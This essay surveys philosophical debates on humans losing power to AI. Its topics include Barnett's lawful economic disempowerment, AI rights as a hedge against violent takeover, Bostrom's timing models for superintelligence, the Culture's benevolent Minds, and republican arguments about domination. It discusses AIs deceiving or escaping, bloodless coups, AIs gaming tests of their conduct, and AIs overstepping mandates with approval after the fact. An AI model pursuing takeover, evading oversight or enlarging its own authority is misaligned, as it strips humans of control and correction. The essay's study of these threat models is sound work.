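Barnett uses the landowning aristocracy to show that a group can lose its dominance without its members becoming worse off. Before the Industrial Revolution, this small class owned most of the capital and controlled politics. Within a century or two it had lost most of its influence, but many aristocrats prospered. Some invested in industry, and even those who didn't could often keep or improve their standard of living, because most of the new wealth did not come at their expense.

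Suppose humans start with 99% of all wealth and AIs with 1%. Human wealth grows by 5% a year and AI wealth by 10%, perhaps because humans spend much of their income while AIs reinvest theirs. After about 198 years, humans own only 1% of all wealth, but they are about 15,000 times richer than when they started. Because humans get richer every year even as their share shrinks, this is one possible answer to Bales's question of how an exchange that both sides wanted could leave one of them powerless.

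The example assumes that AIs earn enough to save, which one reader of Barnett's essay doubted. Industrial workers narrowed the wealth gap with landowners by earning wages. But people could copy AIs cheaply, so competition might push an AI's wages down to the cost of running it, while humans begin with all the wealth. AIs would then do nearly all the work and own almost nothing, and the humans who owned the computers would receive the income.

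Barnett replied that AIs could earn more than their running costs until they saturated the labour market, and that regulation might keep their numbers down indefinitely. He suggested that if OpenAI's GPT-4o owned itself, it might earn $20 a month, which would pay for its computing and perhaps leave something over. He is probably right that some AIs could save. But if wages fell to subsistence, AIs would need gifts, inheritances or some other source of capital to end up with most of the economy, so the scenario would be less likely than he supposes.

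Barnett's claim about absolute living standards is convincing for goods that an economy can produce in almost any quantity. Someone cured of cancer is just as healthy however much AIs own. Shares matter more for things in fixed supply, because humans have to outbid AIs for them. Shares also matter for collective decisions. If institutions decide by adding up money or interests, people with 1% of the total will rarely change the result, however rich they are in absolute terms.

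The decline of the aristocracy is also a reassuring example partly because the factory workers and merchants who gained from it had at least as good a claim to wealth and influence as dukes did. Whether AIs would have such a claim depends on what kind of minds they have, which we can't learn from how well humans live.

### Lawful trade and consent

Barnett has a practical reason for wanting AIs to gain power lawfully. *Consider granting AIs freedom* (Barnett, 2024) argues that AIs with no legal way to pursue their own goals would have reason to deceive people or escape, and that legal freedoms would let them pursue those goals openly.

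Salib and Goldstein (2026) use game theory to argue that present law leaves humans and AIs in a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does best by disempowering or destroying the other, whatever the other does, even though the conflict would be very damaging. They propose giving AIs rights to make contracts, hold property and sue for injuries, so that both sides have more to gain from peace. AIs would need the same rights to accumulate most of the world's wealth, so a policy that prevents a violent takeover could make a peaceful one more likely.

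Barnett doesn't think legality is enough to make an outcome acceptable. A reader asked him about AIs that legally bought up farmland for other purposes until large numbers of people could no longer provide for themselves. He answered that mass destitution and death would be bad whoever caused them, although he thinks abundance makes such an outcome unlikely.

If AIs seized every government in a bloodless coup and then gave everyone the income that Barnett's retirees have, people would live as well as they would in Barnett's lawful scenario. Barnett's objection to unlawful seizures would still apply to the coup. This seems right, because the AIs would have wronged people by taking what they had not agreed to give.

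However, people who consent to every contract they sign haven't necessarily consented to the overall result, and they could all dislike it. A woman who sells her shares to an AI at a fair price has agreed to that sale, but not to AIs governing civilisation. Her neighbours, who never dealt with AIs, and children born after the transfer have agreed to neither. A company might hire AIs only because its competitors have and it would otherwise fail.

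In a discussion with Nesov, one participant said that he would count a carefully planned capture of governments as a takeover, even without violence, if citizens would strongly object once they understood it. He would not call it a takeover if AIs grew rich on wages people knowingly paid them. Nesov replied that AIs far more capable than humans could game any test based on how they gained power, so he would judge by what humans were left with. If such AIs were very persuasive, people's agreement to a bargain would be weak evidence that it was good for them.

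Even perfect consent would not reduce the loss, because Greaves's inequality does not depend on how an event came about. If reaching this future by conquest would be an existential catastrophe, reaching it through sales would be one too, unless a large part of the loss from conquest was its injustice. The lawfulness of the sales mainly affects whether AIs have wronged anyone and whether humans would be entitled to take anything back.

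### What delay costs on each view

The total view and a person-affecting view differ most clearly on how long to wait for advanced AI. Bostrom's essay "Astronomical Waste" (2003) starts from the observation that every year before humanity settles space wastes energy that could have supported enormous numbers of lives. We might therefore expect someone who wants as many good lives as possible to hurry.

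Bostrom concluded the opposite, because galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay loses only a tiny fraction of the possible lives, whereas extinction loses all of them. He calculated that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. For example, ten million years is 1% of a billion years of civilisation.

Almost everyone now alive would die within the first hundred of those ten million years. Bostrom gave speed more weight on a person-affecting view because existing people can benefit only if the technology arrives before they die. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of part of his later book *Superintelligence*, gives the same reason for speed. Safety still matters on this view, because an AI catastrophe would kill existing people too.

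About 170,000 people die each day, or 0.8% of the world's population each year. Suppose AI would have saved all of them. A delay is then worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by at least the following amounts.

| Length of delay | Person-affecting view | Total view, with a billion years at stake |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 0.8 percentage points | 0.0000001 percentage points |
| Ten years | 8 percentage points | 0.000001 percentage points |

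The two views therefore differ by a factor of about eight million. Someone who holds the total view should accept a year's delay for almost any improvement in safety, while someone who counts only existing people should accept it only for a substantial improvement.

Barnett rejects the total view because of results like this. He says that if more than 10²³ people might exist in the future, billions of living people become a rounding error, which he finds ghastly. The total view gives a living person the same weight as anyone else, but future people would vastly outnumber the living. Barnett objects that people with a minute share of the total have no influence on the decision. The retirees in his own scenario could make the same objection to an economy in which AIs have over 99% of the income.

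A critic commenting on the forum version of Bostrom's 2026 paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* tested the idea that existing people take priority with another case, in which everyone in the world becomes infertile but lives happily until death. If only the welfare of people now alive matters, nothing is wrong with this outcome. The critic was confident that practically any elected politician would call it a catastrophe.

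Barnett answered that people show little concern for the distant future in practice. They save little and have fewer and fewer children, and politicians mostly argue about people alive today. He also cited a survey by Stefan Schubert and colleagues, in which people who were asked plainly did not find extinction uniquely bad. In the same research, though, more people did when the questions drew attention to the long-term consequences. Bostrom added that governments spend much less on nuclear waste and climate change than on amenities for current residents.

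This is good evidence that people put the living first, but not that they give future people no weight. Even a tiny weight would matter, because if each of 10²³ possible people counted for a trillionth as much as a living person, together they would outweigh the eight billion now alive by about twelve to one. Barnett therefore needs a limit on how much possible people can count in total, not just a steep discount on each one.

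Existing people's wishes raise a different problem for Barnett, who leans towards preference utilitarianism, the view that what matters is satisfying preferences. Another critic pointed out that people want more than long and healthy lives. They also want things like happy children, a world that doesn't end and a world they can understand. If living people want their descendants to shape the future, AI dominance frustrates that preference even if they remain comfortable. Barnett thinks such wishes are weak compared with the wish not to develop Alzheimer's disease or lose one's parents, and for most people he is probably right. But weak wishes still carry some weight, so the human share matters a little even when only living people count.

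### Bostrom's model of risky surgery

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, works out when to launch superintelligence if only existing people count. He doesn't endorse this as a complete moral view, but thinks it could be part of one. He compares the launch to risky surgery for a fatal heart condition. The patient might die on the table but would otherwise gain many healthy years, and without the operation the small daily chance of dying adds up.

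In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. With it, medicine holds everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. Let x be the chance that the launch immediately kills everyone. Launching increases life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true whenever x is below about 97%. More generally, launching increases quality-adjusted life expectancy if

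x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀),

where m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ are the quality of life before and after.

The 97% limit comes from a model that leaves out, among other things, any preference for having good years sooner, and Bostrom doesn't recommend accepting that much risk. Discounting future years by 3% a year has the same effect on the inequality as adding 3 percentage points to both death rates, and cuts the limit by more than half.

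| Life after a successful launch | Highest risk worth accepting |
|---|---|
| 1,400 years, as good as now | 97% |
| 1,400 years, twice as good | 99% |
| 60 years, as good as now | 33% |
| 60 years, twice as good | 67% |
| 1,400 years, as good as now, discounted at 3% | 44% |

Bostrom also allows for people valuing extra years less when they already have many. He notes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately.

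People can also wait for AI to become safer. Suppose the risk starts at 50%, with the same figures of 40 and 1,400 years and no discounting. If safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year, the best delay is about nine years. If the risk halves every year, the best delay is about four years, because most of the danger is soon gone. If the risk falls by only 1% a year, launching at once is best, because more people would die waiting than the extra safety would save. Bostrom's fuller models show the same pattern, with the best delays usually under ten years. They get much longer only when the risk starts very high and safety improves fairly slowly.

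He expects safety research to progress fastest just after AGI is first built, when researchers can test the real system and get help from it. So the best time to pause is usually then, for a few months or years, before wide deployment. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", but says that it doesn't by itself support any policy, since a badly run pause could do more harm than good. The best date also depends on the person, because people who are old, ill or poor have more to gain from speed than people who are young and comfortable.

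Barnett's retirees would be a success in this model. The only disaster in it is people dying, and the inequality doesn't depend on who owns the economy or the stars. A 1,400-year life of a given quality has the same value in the model whether humans or AIs run civilisation.

### Is it worth waiting for safer AI?

Barnett argues for developing AI faster on similar grounds. He thinks AI could speed up medicine enough to save billions of lives, and that delaying major discoveries by a decade could contribute to around a billion premature deaths. A billion seems high, since at 170,000 deaths a day, about 620 million people would die in ten years from all causes, including some that medicine could not prevent.

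Barnett thinks a government that forces companies to pause is harming people, not just withholding a benefit. He compares such a government to someone who holds a gun to a surgeon's head while the patient dies. The comparison works only if the operation is reasonably safe for everyone else in the hospital, and Barnett grants that his case depends largely on the risk being low.

In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström says that arguing for faster AI development is abhorrent in present circumstances, and he reads Bostrom's paper as mostly making that argument. Häggström was 58 when he wrote this and worried that AI might kill him before he turned 65. So a person can oppose haste out of concern for people alive now, including himself.

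The case for a pause then depends largely on how much it would reduce existential risk. Barnett doubts that even a long, well-timed pause would reduce the risk by more than a tiny amount, while another participant in the same debate thought a five-year pause could halve it. About 4% of people would die in five years at the present rate, so a pause that halved the risk would be worthwhile for existing people if the risk started above roughly 8%. Barnett could accept that calculation and still oppose the pause, because he rejects the premise that it would halve the risk.

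Nesov replies to Barnett that waiting even 1,000 years would use up little of the long future. On the total view this is correct, since 1,000 years is a millionth of a billion years. But it doesn't answer Barnett's concern about people who would be dead by then. Nesov therefore adds cryonics to the argument, which means freezing people after death in the hope that future medicine can revive them.

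Barnett says he could never persuade everyone he cares about to sign up for cryonics, and that even if it worked, people would still have to grow old, fall ill and die first. There is also the question of odds. If we ignore the few years left to someone who will die before a perfectly safe AI arrives, waiting is better for them only if cryonics is more likely to work than they are to survive an immediate launch. If the launch carries a 10% risk of death, cryonics would have to work more than 90% of the time. If cryonics has only a 5% chance of working, waiting is better only when the launch risk exceeds 95%.

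Slowing ageing without superintelligence would strengthen Nesov's argument more. Bostrom imagines people becoming confident that the rate of age-related decline will fall by 90% within five years. Waiting 50 years for superintelligence would then carry less risk of death than waiting ten years does now, and a much longer delay could be in the interest of people alive today.

### Lives long enough to need the stars

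Someone can agree that only existing people count and still object to Barnett's future, because those people might live long enough to want the stars for themselves. Nesov suspects that people accept permanent disempowerment as a good outcome because they picture short-lived humans, whom the distant future doesn't affect, rather than people who live for trillions of years and eventually become superintelligent. Nesov would therefore ask whether each human ends up with at least a star, or the equivalent in computing power.

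A reader told Nesov that it would be no tragedy if 90% of the galaxy went to alien purposes and 10% to human flourishing. That outcome would meet Nesov's test, because 10% of the Milky Way is at least ten billion stars, more than one for each person alive today. He objects to people having too little in absolute terms, which is compatible with Barnett's claim that relative shares don't matter. Even 1% of the cosmic endowment would be 40 million galaxies, or about 500 million stars per person, so "less than 1%" could mean anything from a flat and a pension to hundreds of millions of stars each.

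People would have to live far longer than the 1,400 years in Bostrom's model before the loss of other galaxies affected them. Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy, is about 2.5 million light years away, so a person with that lifespan would die long before a radio message could get there. Yet 1,400 years is enough to produce his 97% limit. Barnett can therefore appeal to much longer lives as a reason for speed without implying that anyone now alive has a personal stake in distant galaxies.

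Living longer would not be enough either if people's wants stayed modest. Suppose each person is content with 10 kilowatts, roughly the average American's rate of energy use. Over the next five billion years the Sun will give off about 6 × 10⁴³ joules. If eight billion people could store that energy and divide it equally, it would last them about 2 × 10²² years, more than a trillion times the present age of the universe.

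Someone whose energy use grew by 1% a year would exhaust the same allotment in about 4,700 years. An equal share of a galaxy of a hundred billion similar stars would add about 2,500 years, and an equal share of all four billion galaxies another 2,200, even if fetching the energy took no time. People who want their energy use to keep growing like this will run short however humans and AIs divide the universe.

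The objection is most convincing for people with very large but finite ambitions, such as becoming a mind that needs a whole star or living for trillions of years on a much grander scale than humans do now.

The retirees would also have to care about their distant selves for the loss to matter much. At a discount rate of 3%, a year of life 1,000 years from now counts for less than a trillionth of a year today. The loss also hardly matters on what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, that living far beyond seventy adds little to a life. He thinks this view confuses old age with the illness and loneliness that now come with it. In one study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds would give up at most a month of a remaining year of life in exchange for excellent health. A star-sized mind in the far future also might not be the same person as the retiree it came from, in which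 case nobody alive today loses anything if it never exists.

People who do care about the human share have a reason to delay the launch. Suppose a ten-year delay would secure a star for every survivor, while launching now would give everyone an equally long and comfortable life without one. About 8% of people would die during the delay. On average, people alive today would still be better off waiting if having a star made such a life more than about 9% better.

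## Humans cared for by benevolent machines that rule them

People could live as long as they liked and have a star each, yet still have no say in how their civilisation develops. The best-known picture of such a life is the Culture, a society in a series of science fiction novels by Iain M. Banks. Its human citizens lack nothing, and vastly superior machines called Minds run everything.

The Culture has no money, because it can produce more than anyone reasonably asks for. People live in perfect health for about four hundred years and then usually choose to die. They can look however they like, and glands in their brains release pleasant drugs on command. The Minds run the major ships and population centres, and the society has lasted around eleven thousand years. Banks gives its humans and machines one desire they can't satisfy at home, "the urge not to feel useless". They deal with it through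 good works, mostly by interfering in less advanced civilisations to help them.

The Culture is a good test of whether human control matters in itself, because its citizens don't suffer from poverty, cruelty or neglect. Some people still object that humans there no longer matter to their own history, and others that humans are not free, however kind the Minds are. Solving one of these problems may not solve the other.

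### Humans as minor characters

In *Amputation of Destiny* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that the Culture's main fault is having Minds at all. He also objects that its games are complicated but have no lasting consequences, and that people who want something ask a Mind for it instead of working out how to get it. He thinks people should eventually grow into Minds themselves, but in the Culture they don't become any more intelligent in four centuries.

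Yudkowsky compares the Minds to Aslan, the lion in C. S. Lewis's Narnia stories. Four children supposedly help Aslan defeat the White Witch, but Aslan had raised an army before they arrived and could have led it without them. He thinks the plot would make more sense if Lewis had left Aslan out and let the children win on their own.

Yudkowsky then asks readers to imagine having the same technology, health, wealth, freedom and opportunities with or without Minds. If they would prefer to live without the Minds, then the Minds' presence is bad for them, apart from anything the Minds do. An imagined critic objects that nobody could remove the Minds and keep the wealth. Yudkowsky answers that the critic has conceded the point by treating the Minds as a drawback that people accept in exchange for the wealth.

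He proposes that the first superintelligence should, if possible, have no subjective experience, and that its designers should know this for certain, because creating a new kind of sentient being is irreversible and such a being might decide for everyone that humanity's turn was over. He doesn't want to ban minds greater than human ones. If the superintelligence were not a person, existing people could become more intelligent at a pace they enjoyed, and later decide what sort of galaxy to create and who should live in it. Some of the new people might start life as Minds, and others might have a temperament that kept them from feeling overshadowed.

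Yudkowsky would not be satisfied if humans were given small jobs that a Mind could do better in an instant. He also doesn't think the Culture's good works can justify its citizens' lives, since the task of rescuing people ends when nobody needs rescuing. He thinks the citizens' lives should be good enough to need no outside justification, and that the lives themselves should change if they aren't.

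### What readers said in reply

One reader pointed out that among six billion people, somebody would want to become a Mind immediately, which would still leave everyone else a minor character. Yudkowsky suggested separating people who grew too fast, or slowing their subjective time so that nobody got far ahead. Another reader thought this would split society into groups that could hardly talk to one another. The same reader objected that if everyone got identical upgrades, people could stand out only by luck.

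This is a serious difficulty if the aim is for each person to matter, since a neighbour who has become a Mind overshadows people as much as a manufactured Mind does. Yudkowsky's plan is better at keeping humanity as a whole in the leading role, because whoever ended up with the most power would have come from human society.

The same distinction helps answer a reader who said he would never be the main character anyway, so he didn't care as long as the story continued. He is right that most individuals would lose very little influence. But people who will never hold office often want their country to govern itself, and someone could feel the same way about humanity. This reader evidently didn't, and he welcomed new superintelligences for the sake of diversity.

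Others argued that humans and Minds need each other. One reader said that ambitious people have destroyed many societies and that humans need something like the Minds to stop them. Yudkowsky's unconscious superintelligence could presumably stop them too. The same reader argued that Minds would find humans useful, just as a country that is worse at making everything can still make something worth trading.

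Another reader answered this with an example. Suppose a Mind can make 1,000 widgets or 2,000 gadgets in a year, and a human can make one of either. Together they can make 501 widgets and 1,000 gadgets. If the resources that support the human went into a second Mind, the two Minds could make 1,000 widgets and 2,000 gadgets. The human therefore has a useful job only if nobody is willing or able to replace the human with a second Mind.

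The economist Robin Hanson complained that the post was one of a series of wish lists and that Yudkowsky should argue for his intuitions. Yudkowsky replied that when the question was what people ultimately want, he didn't know what to offer except images that bring out the preference. That seems a fair description of his method, but it limits the result to people who have the preference. Several readers considered the same images and didn't have it, and people born in the Culture might not either.

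### Purpose when nothing needs human effort

Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) discusses the loss of usefulness at greater length. He supposes that technology has matured and everything has gone well. Machines do all the work better than people could and make many leisure activities unnecessary. For example, nobody has to study mathematics to understand it, because a machine can put the knowledge directly into their head.

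Machines could supply fascination or a sense of achievement in the same way, so boredom is easy to cure. It is harder to satisfy people who want to actually be useful, not just feel useful. The machines could leave some theorems for them to prove, but proving a theorem that a machine has deliberately left unproved is hardly a pioneering discovery. The machines could also leave some dangers in place, but there is something wrong with asking for people to be left in danger so that you can rescue them.

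One reader of Yudkowsky's post recalled a scene in Banks's *Look to Windward* in which a composer asks a Mind whether it could write music as beautiful as his. It could, but it tells him that this doesn't diminish his achievement, and the reader remembered a comparison with climbing a mountain when a helicopter could reach the top. This is reassuring about activities people do partly for their own sake, such as composing, climbing and chess, but less so about medicine, where the point is to cure the patient.

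How much purpose people would keep depends on how widely they want to matter. A parent or an old friend can be irreplaceable to a few people, whatever machines can do, but someone who needs to change the course of the whole world would probably lack purpose. Bostrom is fairly hopeful, because he expects that people without urgent problems would notice subtler moral and aesthetic values, "a universe iridescent with values" that they now overlook.

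However, most of this loss has little to do with who is in charge. If humans kept complete control of equally capable machines, the machines would still be better than people at medicine and mathematics. A human-run civilisation with the Culture's technology would have the same shortage of useful work. It could refuse the machines' help, but this would be artificial in much the same way as asking a Mind to leave a problem unsolved.

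Unlike humans ruled by machines, humans in charge would still have to decide what their civilisation should do. A machine could advise them, but if it made those decisions for them, it would be in charge instead. Yudkowsky's complaint is therefore more persuasive as an objection to machines making the largest decisions than as an objection to machines doing the work.

### A kind master is still a master

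In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky said that if humans were lucky, the machines that got control "might decide to keep us as pets". In *Friendly AI will still be our master*, Sparrow (2023) argues that even this outcome would be a disaster. He relies on republicanism, a theory of freedom whose leading modern defender is Philip Pettit.

Republican philosophers hold that people are free only if nobody has the power to stop them at will from doing what they want. On a more common view, it is enough that nobody actually stops them. Pettit says that one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in choices the other is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary if nothing forces the more powerful party to follow the interests of the people affected, as those people see them. On this view, a dog allowed to roam the whole house is not free, because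 its owner could shut it in a room at any time.

Sparrow considers whether an AI could be friendly enough to escape this charge. An AI that interfered only for people's benefit would still be a dictator, even if a benevolent one. Sparrow thinks it would be an improvement if the AI asked people what they want and then carried out their decisions. But he says citizens are free under a government only if they can restrain it when they reject its reasons, as a last resort by overthrowing it, and nobody could overthrow a superintelligence.

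Designers might instead guarantee that the AI would never want to harm anyone. Sparrow replies that the AI could still harm people if it wanted to, so they would remain subject to its will. They would be free only if the AI *could not* act against their interests. He doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence, or that a machine with permanently fixed desires would count as a genuine agent. Fixing its desires would also be dangerous if its idea of human interests were slightly wrong.

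Under Pettit's "eyeball test", people are free from domination if they can look each other in the eye without fear or flattery. Sparrow expects humans to fail this test with AIs. They would try to please the machines, as dogs try to please their owners, and would find it harder to make plans while worrying about how their superiors might react. People as secure as the Culture's citizens might never feel this pressure, but Sparrow would still call them unfree because they would depend on the Minds' goodwill, whether or not they thought about it.

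Even so, he allows that there might be circumstances in which people should agree to become AI's pets. He thinks the benefits would have to be spectacular, and that people should recognise the prospect as a threat.

### Luck's comparison with God

Not everyone finds the prospect threatening. Steve Wozniak, who co-founded Apple, has said that people should want to be the family pet. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, doesn't go that far, but he doubts that losing freedom to a friendly AI would be so bad. He sets out Sparrow's argument in numbered steps, which in shortened form are:

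1. People should want to be free.
2. If they should want to be free, they should not want anything to dominate them.
3. If they should not want domination, they should not want a friendly superintelligent AI to exist.
4. Therefore they should not want such an AI to exist.

Sparrow supports premise 3, which links domination to friendly AI, with an argument that Luck breaks into two further premises:

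5. If people should not want domination, they should not want anything to exist that could interfere arbitrarily in their choices.
6. A friendly superintelligent AI could interfere arbitrarily in their choices.

He then puts God in the place of the AI. He uses the philosopher Richard Swinburne's conception of God as all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly free, and therefore perfectly good. Such a God would interfere only for good reasons, but humans wouldn't control the interference, and they couldn't overthrow God or meet God as an equal. God also can't want to do evil, yet few people conclude that God isn't an agent. Luck adds that a decent person may be unable to want to torture a child for fun, and is no less an agent because of it.

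Anyone who accepts Sparrow's argument should therefore hope that God doesn't exist. Some people do hope so, and the comparison gives them no reason to reject the argument. But anyone who would welcome God's existence has to reject one of the premises. Luck rejects premise 1 as it stands, because he thinks people shouldn't want to be completely free.

He supports this with a story about a decadent future humanity that decides to attack every alien civilisation that might become a rival. In one version, humanity's AI cannot act against human interests, and humans destroy or dominate all other sentient life. In the other, the AI can act against human interests when that is right, and it prevents the war. The second future is clearly better, even though the AI dominates humanity.

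Luck concludes that people should want to be free, but not so free that nothing could dominate them for the right reasons. The ideal dominator would leave them as much freedom as it could while keeping the power to step in. He compares this to parenting. The philosopher Anca Gheaus argues that children can't get adequate care and intimacy unless their parents have some power over them, so parents should dominate their children as little as possible, but still to some extent. Luck grants that adults lack the vulnerability that justifies such power over children.

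The story about aliens shows that something should be able to stop humans from committing atrocities, but not that it should also govern their cities and decide how they settle space. Police can stop a murder, and citizens can still be free if they control the police. Luck could answer that any power strong enough to prevent a galactic war is strong enough to do nearly anything else, so whatever protected humans from such a war would also be their master. Sparrow already allows that some benefits might be worth a loss of freedom, so he and Luck would then disagree mainly about whether this protection was one of them.

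People who welcome God's existence usually believe that God cannot go wrong. Nobody has that assurance about a machine, and Luck himself isn't particularly confident that a friendly AI would be the right kind of dominator. A person could also accept a master who had always existed but refuse to build one.

### Could anything restrain the machines?

Bales notes in passing that AIs could restrain one another. They might develop institutions that kept their members from having power over humans, or that made such power legitimate, perhaps because some AIs cared about human flourishing and others didn't. He still considers domination likely, but only because he is discussing AIs that don't care about people. The Culture's Minds do care, so such restraints are much more plausible among them.

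But they might not make humans free. Laws against cruelty protect a dog from its owner, yet dogs have no say in whether humans repeal those laws. Similarly, a court of Minds could protect people from any one Mind but leave them subject to the Minds as a group. By Pettit's standard, people would need some control over the court to be free.

Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, gives reasons to doubt that humans could exercise such control. His example is much more modest than the Culture. A superintelligent AI has authority over a single domain, such as checking that countries comply with a treaty. Humans can override or dissolve it, and its mandate expires unless they renew it. Rost also assumes that the AI genuinely tries to do its job.

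Rost compares this with a central bank, which most legislators couldn't run but can still supervise. They can see whether it meets its inflation target, question its leaders and replace them. If one of these checks is weak, the others can make up for it. With a superintelligence, he argues, the checks weaken together, because all of them depend on the overseers' ability to judge what the AI is doing. The AI might be the only one able to tell whether the overseers were measuring its performance properly.

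Republican theorists normally respond to domination by reforming institutions. Rost thinks this remedy "loses its target" when the source of domination is the gap in ability between AI and humans. He allows that his analysis might change if several superintelligences with different objectives checked one another, which fits Bales's suggestion. But he thinks political theorists would still need to work out what it means for people to contest the decisions of something far more capable than they are.

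A limited mandate would also tend to grow. Rost describes legislatures handing over another domain because the AI did well in the last one, and crises in which the AI exceeds its powers and people approve afterwards because its actions worked. So a society could become like the Culture through a series of democratic votes. *On visions of a good future for humanity*, an essay on life with superintelligence, describes a darker possibility, in which people first give up some control voluntarily and then suddenly lose the rest by force.

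Rost's tests don't condemn everything, since they give mixed results for courts, central banks and the European Commission. He cites these results in reply to the suspicion that tests drawn largely from democratic and republican theory were bound to condemn a superhuman ruler. But he accepts that where such a ruler fails the tests, some of the failures may reveal limits in the theory as well as faults in the ruler.

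### Governing like a law of physics

Nesov suggests in *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* that superintelligent rule need not be coercive. Every detail of what humans do obeys the laws of physics, yet physics doesn't coerce them. A superintelligence that aimed at non-coercion could similarly shape the world weaker minds live in while leaving their decisions and values to them. *Human Agency in a Superintelligent World* argues further that people don't lose their influence over an action just because something else foresees it or carries it out for them.

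This argument is persuasive about agency. A citizen of the Culture who decides to learn the violin has made a real decision, even if a Mind predicted it years earlier. But slaves make real decisions too, and Pettit asks whether somebody else could overrule those decisions. An avalanche can kill a climber without dominating her, because it has no will. *Superintelligence Can't Solve the Problem of Deciding What You'll Do* denies that the potential for manipulation or physical destruction sets a superintelligence apart from the physical world. A republican would say it does, because a superintelligence could choose to use that potential.

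Nesov's comparison would be more convincing if the superintelligence behaved more like a physical law, for example by setting up rules against interfering with humans that nothing, including itself, could ever repeal. People would then live under something nearly as impersonal as gravity, and the AI would come close to meeting Sparrow's condition that it could not act against them. Yudkowsky's unconscious superintelligence might also be more like gravity than a master, although it would still pursue goals.

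The drawback is that nobody could correct the rules, so if they didn't cover something like Luck's war against the aliens, the superintelligence would have to let it happen. Designers would have to choose between a guardian that can respond to new situations but could misuse that power, and one that can do neither.

### How much of a good future depends on freedom?

Even if Sparrow is right that people in the Culture are not free, they have not necessarily suffered an existential catastrophe. Greaves allows that things other than welfare could contribute to the value of the future, so lost freedom can count in her inequality even if everyone is happy. Whether the loss is an existential catastrophe depends on how large it is. *Against Agents as an Approach to Aligned Transformative AI* argues that creating superintelligent agents, even aligned ones, would probably bring about "a kind of existential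 catastrophe", because its author values autonomy very highly.

Let d be the fraction of its value that a future loses if AIs rule the people in it. A free future is worth 1, the same future under the Minds is worth 1 − d, and extinction is worth 0. If humanity would otherwise certainly have been free, rule by the Minds is an existential catastrophe when d is greater than α. To meet this condition, freedom must account for more than half of a free future's value if α is 50%, and more than nine-tenths if α is 90%.

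The higher figure is very hard to believe. By Pettit's standard, most people in history probably lived under some form of domination, as slaves, serfs, subjects of absolute rulers, or wives whose husbands had legal power over them. Ending these arrangements was an enormous moral improvement, but few people would say that a well-treated subject's life under an absolute king was worth less than a tenth of the same life in a republic. The Culture's citizens also live far better than any king's subjects did.

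A republican could reply that the subjects of past kings could hope their descendants would be free, whereas rule by the Minds might never end. Endless rule would make the total loss much larger, but the total value of those future lives would grow too, so the fraction lost needn't change. A better reply is that other goods depend on freedom. Pettit thinks justice and democracy do, and someone who agrees with Yudkowsky could add the value of humanity making its own history. Together these could plausibly make up half the value of the future. They could hardly make up nine-tenths unless love, pleasure, beauty and knowledge were worth very little without them.

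Whether rule by the Minds is an existential catastrophe also depends on how likely humans were to be free otherwise. If Nesov is right that any lasting human future will exist under superintelligent governance, hardly any such future would be free in Sparrow's sense. Suppose d is 0.6, so that a future under the Minds is worth 0.4 and a free one is worth 1. If freedom had been certain, losing it removes 60% of the expected value. If freedom had a 50% chance, the expected value beforehand was 0.7 and the loss is 43%. If it had a 10% chance, the loss is 13%. With α at 50%, rule by the Minds is an existential catastrophe only if humanity previously had more than a two-thirds chance of staying free.

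Sparrow would answer that people can still decide not to build superintelligence. In his view, they have good reason not to, even if the loss of freedom is not an existential catastrophe.

### Two billion galaxies or one

The complaint about lost freedom and the complaint about lost resources can favor different worlds. In a hypothetical guarded world, benevolent AIs permanently rule humans, who have two billion galaxies, half of the cosmic endowment. In a hypothetical independent world, humans have one galaxy and AIs have the rest, but no AI can interfere with the humans. People live equally long and comfortable lives in both.

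Someone who cares only about freedom will condemn the guarded world and find nothing wrong with the independent one, whereas someone who cares only about resources will much prefer the guarded world and may consider the independent one an existential catastrophe. Both might say that humanity has "lost control of its future", but the first would mean that humans have lost their freedom and the second that they have lost resources.

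The table combines the two complaints, using the same formulas as before for the value of x galaxies. The assumptions are again that humanity would otherwise have kept the whole endowment and stayed free, and that the AIs' own use of galaxies is worth nothing. Rule by AIs removes a fraction d of the value the resources would otherwise have had.

| Value of x galaxies | Guarded world is a catastrophe at α = 50% if d exceeds | Guarded world is a catastrophe at α = 90% if d exceeds | Loss in the independent world | Independent world is better if d exceeds |
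|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to x | 0% | 80% | Nearly 100% | 99.99999995% |
| Logarithm of (1 + x) | 48% | 90% | About 97% | 97% |
| x/(x + 1) | 50% | 90% | 50% | 50% |
| x/(x + 0.01) | 50% | 90% | About 1% | 1% |

The top row has a zero because humans in the guarded world have already lost half the galaxies, so any further loss takes them past the threshold. With the other formulas, two billion galaxies are nearly as good as four billion, and the guarded world is a catastrophe only if freedom is worth about as much as everything else combined.

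The last column shows how much value people would give up for independence. If value is proportional to resources, a person should choose the independent world only if life under the Minds is worth less than a two-billionth of the same life in freedom. If one galaxy already provides nearly all the value anyone could want, even a slight preference for freedom is enough to justify choosing independence. So people who object to the Culture mainly because its citizens are unfree should hope that value levels off early as resources grow, since otherwise independence would mean giving up almost everything else.

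The independent world might not be secure. AIs with four billion galaxies would be far stronger than humans with one, and could presumably invade if they wanted to. A treaty would protect the humans only if the AIs kept it. If a difference in ability is enough for domination, as Rost thinks, humans wouldn't escape it just by having their own territory and government. Small countries already live beside neighbours that could conquer them, but they can find allies about as strong as those neighbours, while the only such allies for these humans would be other AIs.

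Distance could eventually free humans from relying on the goodwill of AIs. Nesov points out that gravity holds clusters of galaxies together while the universe expands, so their inhabitants can stay in contact for trillions of years. Separate clusters drift apart until nothing can travel between them. If humans had a cluster to themselves, AIs outside it would eventually be permanently unable to reach them. If AIs held the neighbouring galaxies in the same cluster, humans would have to rely on their goodwill for as long as both survived.

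## AIs that use the endowment to live good lives of their own

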